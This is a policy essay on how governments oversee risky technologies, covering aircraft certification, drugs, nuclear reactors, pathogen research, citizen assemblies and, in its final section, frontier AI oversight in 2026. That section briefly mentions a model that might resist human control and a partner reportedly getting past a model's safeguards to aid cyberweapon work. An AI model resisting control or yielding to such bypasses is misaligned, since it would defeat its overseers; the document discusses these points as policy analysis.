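The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service after being grounded for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA a say over which of a manufacturer's employees could act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The act also required better documentation of safety assessments and of how pilots would respond to a fault (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*, 2026).

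The law did not stop Boeing employees from pressuring the representatives. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. Nobody died. According to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), the FAA found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's factory and its fuselage supplier. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had already decided that it did not meet the standards.

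Boeing's fine was $3.1 million, the most the law allowed. The company made nearly $20 billion in gross profit in 2018, so at that rate it would earn the money back in about an hour and twenty minutes. Richard Blumenthal, the senator who had led an investigation into the accident, said that Boeing could treat such fines as a cost of doing business. The FAA's power over production was stronger, and it limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month until October 2025.

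Since then the FAA has handed back some of Boeing's authority. For eight months the company and the agency alternated weeks issuing the certificates that declare a finished aircraft safe to fly. The FAA (2026) reported similar findings from both, and in July it let Boeing issue all of these certificates for the 737 MAX and 787. The comparison is reassuring about workmanship, but it reveals little about whether the representatives would report a design flaw, which was the problem with MCAS.

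In October 2026 the FAA approved the MAX 10, the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. The agency required an improved system for measuring the angle of attack before approving the plane, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to an old design, which is how MCAS came about.

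### Thalidomide and the cost of caution

The FDA's handling of thalidomide is the usual example of a regulator that held firm. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer trained in medicine and pharmacology. By law, Merrell could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

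Kelsey found the safety data thin and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage, and she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell contacted the FDA about 50 times to press for approval, but Kelsey's superiors supported her. That November, doctors abroad connected the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

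The drug company Merrell had to supply the evidence, and an official independent of the company judged it. Congress strengthened this arrangement in 1962 by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that their drugs work.

Peltzman estimated in 1973 that that law had also more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market, though others thought there were additional causes. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by two years leads to 2,000 deaths, but the patients' families will probably never know that a treatment existed. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a congressional hearing, whereas one who delays a good drug rarely does. Because the public sees only the first mistake, regulators have a reason to be too cautious, just as politicians have a reason to neglect flood walls.

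### Did regulation hold back nuclear power?

Critics of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) think it has made the same mistake on a much larger scale. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Our World in Data, a research group, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. By those estimates, each reactor built in place of a coal plant would save about 200 lives a year. If licensing made reactors too expensive to build, safety rules may have caused many more deaths than they prevented.

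The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no permits to build new power reactors between 1979 and 2012. The two reactors it then approved at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost roughly $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval.

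Regulation explains only part of this. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1970s, interest rates rose, and natural gas later became cheap. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in the cost of American reactors between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some of the extra supervision was a response to regulation, so the two causes are hard to separate.

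The critics have persuaded politicians of both parties. In 2024 large majorities in Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and helped the NRC hire staff. It also required the agency to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump went further. His Executive Order 14300 called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations (quoted in *Navigating Nuclear*, National Law Review, 2026), set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors, and directed the agency to consider economic and security benefits alongside safety.

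The first results came in October 2026. One new rule lets companies support an application with test data from reactors built for the energy and defence departments, though they must still explain any differences that could affect safety (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). Another sets limits of 18, 12 or 6 months on hearings at which members of the public and others contest a licence, and starts them before the NRC's staff finish their technical review. Such hearings had often taken years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). After public comments, the agency dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a much larger, 553-page change to licensing that was still a proposal in July.

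The hearing limits apply only to cases announced from 3 December 2026, so they have no track record yet. The NRC says neither new rule lowers safety standards, but opponents worry about the agency's independence. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, some told the agency that military data might be classified, which would make it hard for civilians to check. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. Commissioners who can be dismissed this way are less free to refuse a licence for a reactor the president wants.

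Staffing may matter more than the deadlines. Suppose a review needs 30 years of one person's work. Twenty people can finish it in 18 months, but 15 people would still have a quarter of the work left by then. The agency has been losing people, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

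A regulator can review designs faster without being weakened. In May 2025 the NRC approved a revised NuScale design in under two years, ahead of schedule, under procedures that predated the executive order. The review of NuScale's first design had taken about three and a half years, though the second review could reuse some of that work. This favours adding staff, as the ADVANCE Act attempts to do, over cutting staff while imposing deadlines.

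Someone still has to compare the danger of a reactor with the danger of doing without it. If the NRC makes that comparison, it takes on some of the promotional role that Congress separated from regulation in 1974. If nobody does, the people harmed by coal smoke are not counted. Congress could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the NRC to judge whether a design meets the limit. Loosening controls is also easier to justify for reactors than for some other technologies, because decades of operation and several meltdowns have shown roughly how bad an accident can be.

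### Expertise for legislators

Legislators need their own technical advisers to help them set such limits and check whether a regulator is enforcing them. Few legislators are scientists, and the people who explain a technology to them often work for the industry or for the agency that regulates it.

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for independent advice. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. Congressional committees requested the studies. The office gathered outside experts and affected groups to advise its staff, and described the likely effects of several policies without recommending one. It produced about 750 reports. In a 1993 report, it estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington on a calm, clear night could kill 1 million to 3 million people.

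The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 200 staff and a budget of about $22 million, roughly 1% of legislative branch spending. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Critics said that OTA's studies often took too long to help with a vote and that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. OTA closed in September 1995, despite support from members of both parties.

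Several bodies now share the work of advising Congress on technology. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the National Academies, a private institution, carries out longer studies under contract. The GAO began experimenting with technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, which has since grown to more than 100 people. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. A House committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money.

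Nobody has shown that Congress made worse decisions about technology after 1995, and OTA might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Congress already had warnings about delegation. In November 2011, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that some FAA offices were not dealing effectively with company representatives who performed poorly. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers told it that a company under financial pressure could not be relied on to judge its own designs.

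## Can ordinary citizens help to govern dangerous research?

Expert advisers can tell a legislature how dangerous an experiment might be, but they are often colleagues of the people who want to run it. In the 1970s, a dispute over genetic engineering led one American city to ask a panel of residents instead.

### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading American biologists, worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease, asked colleagues around the world to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to set precautions according to each experiment's estimated danger and to postpone the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of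 Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. NIH thus both funded the research and wrote its safety rules, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors.

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists stopped their own work before anyone was hurt, though no law required them to. Two of the organisers, Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, wrote in 1995 that scientists had reached a consensus and avoided restrictive legislation by being open about the risks.

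Critics fault the Asilomar conference for the lack of legislation. Laboratory technicians, environmental groups and people living near the laboratories had no representatives there. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, so participants discussed how to do the research safely, not whether to do it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. More recently, the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut have argued that the conference let scientists decide which questions the public could raise.

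Both readings fit the facts, because the scientists took the danger seriously and also kept control of the decision. The narrow agenda is probably one reason they could agree within four days.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a local weekly newspaper reported the plan, the city council held two crowded hearings, the first on the day NIH released its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an activist account from the time, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and later extended it.

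The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. He chose nine residents, including a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a public health nurse and a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital. Two members were physicians, but Cambridge Day reports that no member had done biological research. In an August 1976 letter, Sullivan explained why he had rejected two other designs (City of Cambridge, 1976). He wrote that a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would turn into a contest for the neutral votes. A board of scientists would be hard to fill with people who had not already made up their minds, because the dispute had begun among scientists.

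Sullivan asked the board only whether the research might harm public health in the city, so it too had a narrow agenda. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans and safety reports. Sullivan gave the members two months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*, but they took four. They met twice a week and heard each side in turn, like a jury. That December they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards. In their report, they argued that the inner circles of science should not settle such matters alone.

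The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson both praised the board's work, though they disagreed about the research. Wald was a Nobel laureate, and Meselson later traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's ban and then passed the board's proposals 9–0, with the mayor voting in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory in the city and banned the most hazardous class of experiments. It also added several local requirements:

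- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train everyone who worked in the laboratory.
- Its safety committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider from the community, whom the city's health board had to approve.
- It had to investigate unusual illnesses among the staff and report them to the city.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.
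- The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

The National Library of Medicine notes that the technicians' seats and the compulsory training went beyond the federal rules. Both measures concern the people who would handle the organisms, whom Asilomar had left out. We would expect this kind of contribution from Landemore's argument for varied groups, although one case cannot confirm it. The oversight was also cheap. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports estimates of $11,000 to $24,000 a year for the city committee, and the fiercest argument at one council meeting was over who should pay.

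In 1980 the council revived the review board to consider commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Cambridge became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres, and the city committee still exists under a slightly different name. Local regulation did not drive the industry away. Some people think the regulation helped, because companies knew what the city would demand, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted them anyway.

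The epidemics that people feared never came, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. With hindsight, the board was right to let the research proceed. Nobody knows whether it would have recognised and stopped an experiment that was too dangerous. An official had also handpicked the members, so they were neither elected nor a fair sample of the city.

### Who decides about dangerous pathogens?

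The later dispute over "gain-of-function" research is about experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, though the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The possible accident is much larger here, because a mistake could start a pandemic and put people everywhere at risk.

In early 2012 a federal advisory board met to decide whether scientists should publish two papers on altering a lethal bird flu virus. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that senior NIH officials argued for publication, including Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the work. The board voted in favor of publishing both.

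Two years later, government laboratories had several accidents. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax, and someone found forgotten smallpox vials in an NIH storeroom. That July about 20 people, most of them academics, met and called for a proper comparison of the risks and benefits of the research. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one expressing confidence in existing standards. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for selected experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. The public could see the pause and the debate that followed, but Arturo Casadevall, who took part in the July meeting, attributed the attention the meeting received largely to luck.

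The pause ended in 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review proposals. According to Third World Network (2020), an advocacy group, only government officials could belong to it, and the department did not publish their names. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) adds that the department released neither the committee's assessments nor the number of projects withdrawn after referral. A web page that had listed approved projects stopped working. The department said confidentiality let reviewers speak candidly. Publishing a proposal might also show an attacker what to try, a risk that does not apply to publishing the reviewers' names.

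The secrecy also frustrated researchers. One scientist told Undark about a grant application from February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. The committee gave the team no template for the documents it wanted, and in July 2024 it rejected the project, partly because so much time had passed.

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy, under which universities and funding agencies would review more kinds of experiment and a government department would also review the riskiest. The Congressional Research Service could not tell how much of these reviews the public would see. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a replacement policy within 120 days. Think Global Health's *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function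 Research Oversight* notes that the order also called for public information about where such research takes place. NIH began ending or suspending projects that June, but the White House missed the deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous. A single national body of officials and experts will review borderline proposals and advise the funding agency, which makes the decision. The body must disclose more than the 2017 committee did, by naming its members and publishing an annual report, though it can leave out sensitive details.

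Residents now have less say than they had in Cambridge in 1977. Universities' own review groups must have at least five members with scientific expertise, but the policy only encourages them to include local people. Institutions that take no federal money have no such obligations. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

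The American Society for Microbiology thinks the ban's categories are so broad that they will hamper the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns for strict rules. Much depends on how reviewers interpret the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt defined, transparent criteria. In late November, researchers were still waiting for NIH's instructions and the suspended projects had not resumed, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a list of regulatory changes.

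A separate NIH proposal would give the public more access to laboratories' incident reports. In August 2026 the agency published a draft to replace the guidelines that date back to 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says that it held six regional listening sessions beforehand, and it took written comments until October. People currently have to file a freedom of information request to read a laboratory's incident reports to NIH. Under the draft, institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH (NIH, 2026).

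### What deliberation does to opinions

People who attend a listening session usually care about the subject already. A citizens' assembly avoids this by choosing members by lot, usually adjusting the sample to match the population's age, sex and education. The members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, also starts with a random sample. Unlike an ordinary opinion poll, it gives participants the same survey before and after they read balanced briefing material, talk in moderated small groups and question experts.

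In 2019 Fishkin's team brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend of political discussion, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. Participants' opinions changed substantially. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%, and members of both parties came to view the other side more warmly. The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news caused the change. But the participants had agreed to attend, and people who would refuse might react differently.

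An earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of the rest of the event. Half the participants first discussed an airport expansion and the other half first discussed how towns should share tax revenue, so researchers could compare the two groups midway. Discussion barely changed opinions about the airport, a well-known local controversy, but it had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about. Most people have also thought little about pathogen research, so deliberation could teach them a lot, but the organisers' choice of material would also influence them more than on a familiar topic.

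Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005 researchers in Colorado put about 60 people into groups of like-minded liberals or conservatives to talk about subjects including climate change. The liberals generally moved further left and the conservatives further right. This shift in groups without opposing members suggests that assemblies need a mixture of views.

In 2017 South Korea used citizen deliberation to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The government suspended construction and put the question to 471 citizens. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, support for finishing had risen from 37% to 60%, and support for stopping from 28% to 40%, as undecided participants took sides. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government, which had campaigned against new reactors, resumed construction of both.

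### Assemblies on AI

In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing what they wanted from European AI policy. Their recommendations were broad, and EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel had little chance to change the law.

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people from those who volunteered. They met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements that use deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. They favoured requiring platforms to verify advertisers and making platforms liable for losses from scams. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar provisions. Politicians were already under pressure to act on fraud, so the citizens' assembly probably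 influenced what the law required more than whether it passed.

Companies have held their own public deliberations, though they can ignore the results. Meta and a Stanford University laboratory ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and published the results in April 2024. Participants tended to accept humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. A second poll later that year covered AI agents, and in 2025 Stanford announced another with Meta, Microsoft and several other companies.

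These events mostly concerned how AI products should behave or how to stop harms people had already seen. None was set up to decide how much risk of catastrophe a developer may take, which is the closest equivalent to the question in Cambridge.

### Objections and replies

Deliberation is slow. The Cambridge board needed four months, and an AI company can release a new model in less time. An assembly is therefore a poor way to judge a particular model or respond to an emergency. It could still set general rules in advance, such as what evidence of safety a company must produce before a release, and leave a regulator to apply them.

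Whoever organises a citizens' assembly can influence its conclusions by choosing the question, the briefing material and the witnesses. Meta, for example, is unlikely to ask the public whether it should stop building AI. Organisers can reduce this influence by having people from opposing sides approve the material and by letting members call their own witnesses, as the Cambridge board could. Neither measure helps if the sponsor has excluded the most important question, so members also need the right to add to the agenda.

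Lay members cannot find a flaw in a laboratory's ventilation or an AI model's safety tests, and they may not know which expert to believe. Judges and ministers have the same difficulty. Cambridge handled this by having scientists answer one another's arguments in front of the board. As Dahl argued about nuclear strategy, experts can estimate a danger, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it to accept. Secret information is a harder problem, because a government can vet a few permanent overseers more easily than a new group of randomly chosen citizens every year.

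Most assemblies also lack the power to make anyone act. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member French climate assembly "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Binding power would create a different problem, since voters cannot remove people chosen by lot. Ireland compromised by putting some recommendations to a referendum. After an assembly of 99 citizens proposed ending the constitutional ban on abortion, two-thirds of voters voted to end it in 2018.

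Like the assemblies in Belgium and Taiwan, the Cambridge board could only advise. But the council had asked the universities to halt the riskier experiments until the board reported, so Harvard had a reason to co-operate and the councillors had to decide at the end. No AI company had to wait for the assemblies to report.

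## Do governments have the capacity to oversee advanced AI?

Governments can make AI companies wait if they have the legal power and enough skilled people to use it. By late 2026, several had assigned officials to oversee frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Most come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. The European Union has the broadest legal powers over these models, and Britain has better-funded testers. The American testing office is small and cannot order a company to do anything.

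### Powers, staff and money

| Overseer | Powers over developers | Access to models | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, order safety measures, restrict or withdraw a model, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can demand it | About 145 staff, some 35 to 37 of them on the most capable models |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | None | Voluntary | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
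| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None | Voluntary | $10–15 million a year; less than a third of AISI's staff |
| California, under SB 53 | Fine up to $1 million per violation | No right to test | Existing emergency and legal offices |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from 2027) | Fine up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No right to test | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

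The EU's powers over AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the requests covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. These powers reach American and Chinese companies because those companies sell in Europe, but they give the EU much less control over a model that a company uses only internally in another country.

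The EU unit responsible for the most capable AI models has 37 officials, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, and it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate that the work needs more than 150 people and attributes slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees for that one company.

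Using the EU's new AI Act enforcement powers may also provoke US retaliation. In July, after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

Britain's institute, AISI, has no regulatory powers and tests models because the companies let it. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The two ratios are compatible if they start from different figures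 for CAISI's budget. The Associated Press uses $10 million a year, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts $15 million. Both calculations put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

CAISI may get more money. Its parent agency, NIST, has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

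More money would not make CAISI independent. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release, but within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). In June administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some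 people think this could give the center more influence, but it could also make unwelcome results harder to publish.

The state laws mainly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The fines are small for large developers. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a penalty of $1.5 billion in Europe but only $1 million in California.

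### A voluntary system and a forced withdrawal

Washington's approach changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required security agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

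The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that resisted human control, would not qualify on those grounds. The order also says it does not authorise mandatory licences for new models.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

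David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could be used to make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, so some observers suspected it of acting on a grudge.

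The legal basis was also uncertain. Export rules can restrict sensitive technology, and a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, might qualify. But people who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members doubted the existing law covered it. He calls the government's case plausible on its face, but says officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

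Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the department relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it released the model more widely in July.

### The secret framework and the September accord

The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place.

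Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the records, which include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Some of the secrecy may be justified, since the details of a hacking test could help attackers or let a company train its model to pass. That is a weaker reason to hide which companies take part or what law the government relies on.

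In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy proposes that officials publish the level of ability that triggers a review of an AI model and a deadline for finishing the review, while keeping their assessment methods classified. Export rules offer a partial precedent. For decades, they have stated publicly how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer must be before controls apply, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

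On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed an accord on how developers should police themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each developer should have four layers of control:

1. systems that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use
2. an internal team that checks those systems
3. an independent outside auditor
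4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

Trump called the accord "morally binding." He said a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But the accord sets no penalties and does not say who picks the auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). If the companies pick the auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did when savings banks could take their fees to another regulator. The accord does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because nobody outside the companies has a right to question them and impose consequences.

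### Is this licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, and makes the case more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government sets the standard that a model must meet, influences who gets early access and tells companies when they may release it. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that other companies could hardly treat a government request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

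Conner works for a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

The evidence for a settled system is limited. The government has forced a company to withdraw models only once, during a feud, and OpenAI may have thought the request to delay was reasonable. In June, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. But a company that loses customers every day its model is offline may give in before a court can rule, so an unlawful threat can work. Conner is right that companies have good reason to behave as if they needed permission.

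A formal licence would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block unsafe models, though with protection against political favouritism.

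Shutting off the model within hours on the basis of a letter took what Mann calls despotic power, but judging whether the model was dangerous takes what he calls infrastructural power. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence. The decision resulted from a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The classified test may have improved matters since then, but nobody outside the government can tell.

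### Audits, state laws or a light touch

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. One bipartisan bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence.

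Supporters of mandatory audits want outside experts to check every frontier developer. Audit firms could pay more than the government does, which would ease the shortage of staff. Audits would reduce the need for a capable regulator but not remove it, because somebody would still have to accredit the auditors and act on their findings.

A new agency could go further and require approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order rules out such a system while building the main thing an approval system would need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. The FDA can rely on clinical trials, a well-understood way to test whether a drug is safe. AI has no equivalent yet, so an agency might approve a dangerous model or delay a harmless one for months.

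Others prefer to leave the work to the states, which have already passed laws, though Trump has tried to stop them. His December 2025 order led to a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold part of about $21 billion in broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous (Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026)). OpenAI proposed a compromise in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would write the main state laws into federal law, prevent states from adding their own rules, and strengthen CAISI. A single national rule would spare companies from following several versions of the same duty. It would also stop California from passing anything stricter, and states have so far acted faster than Congress.

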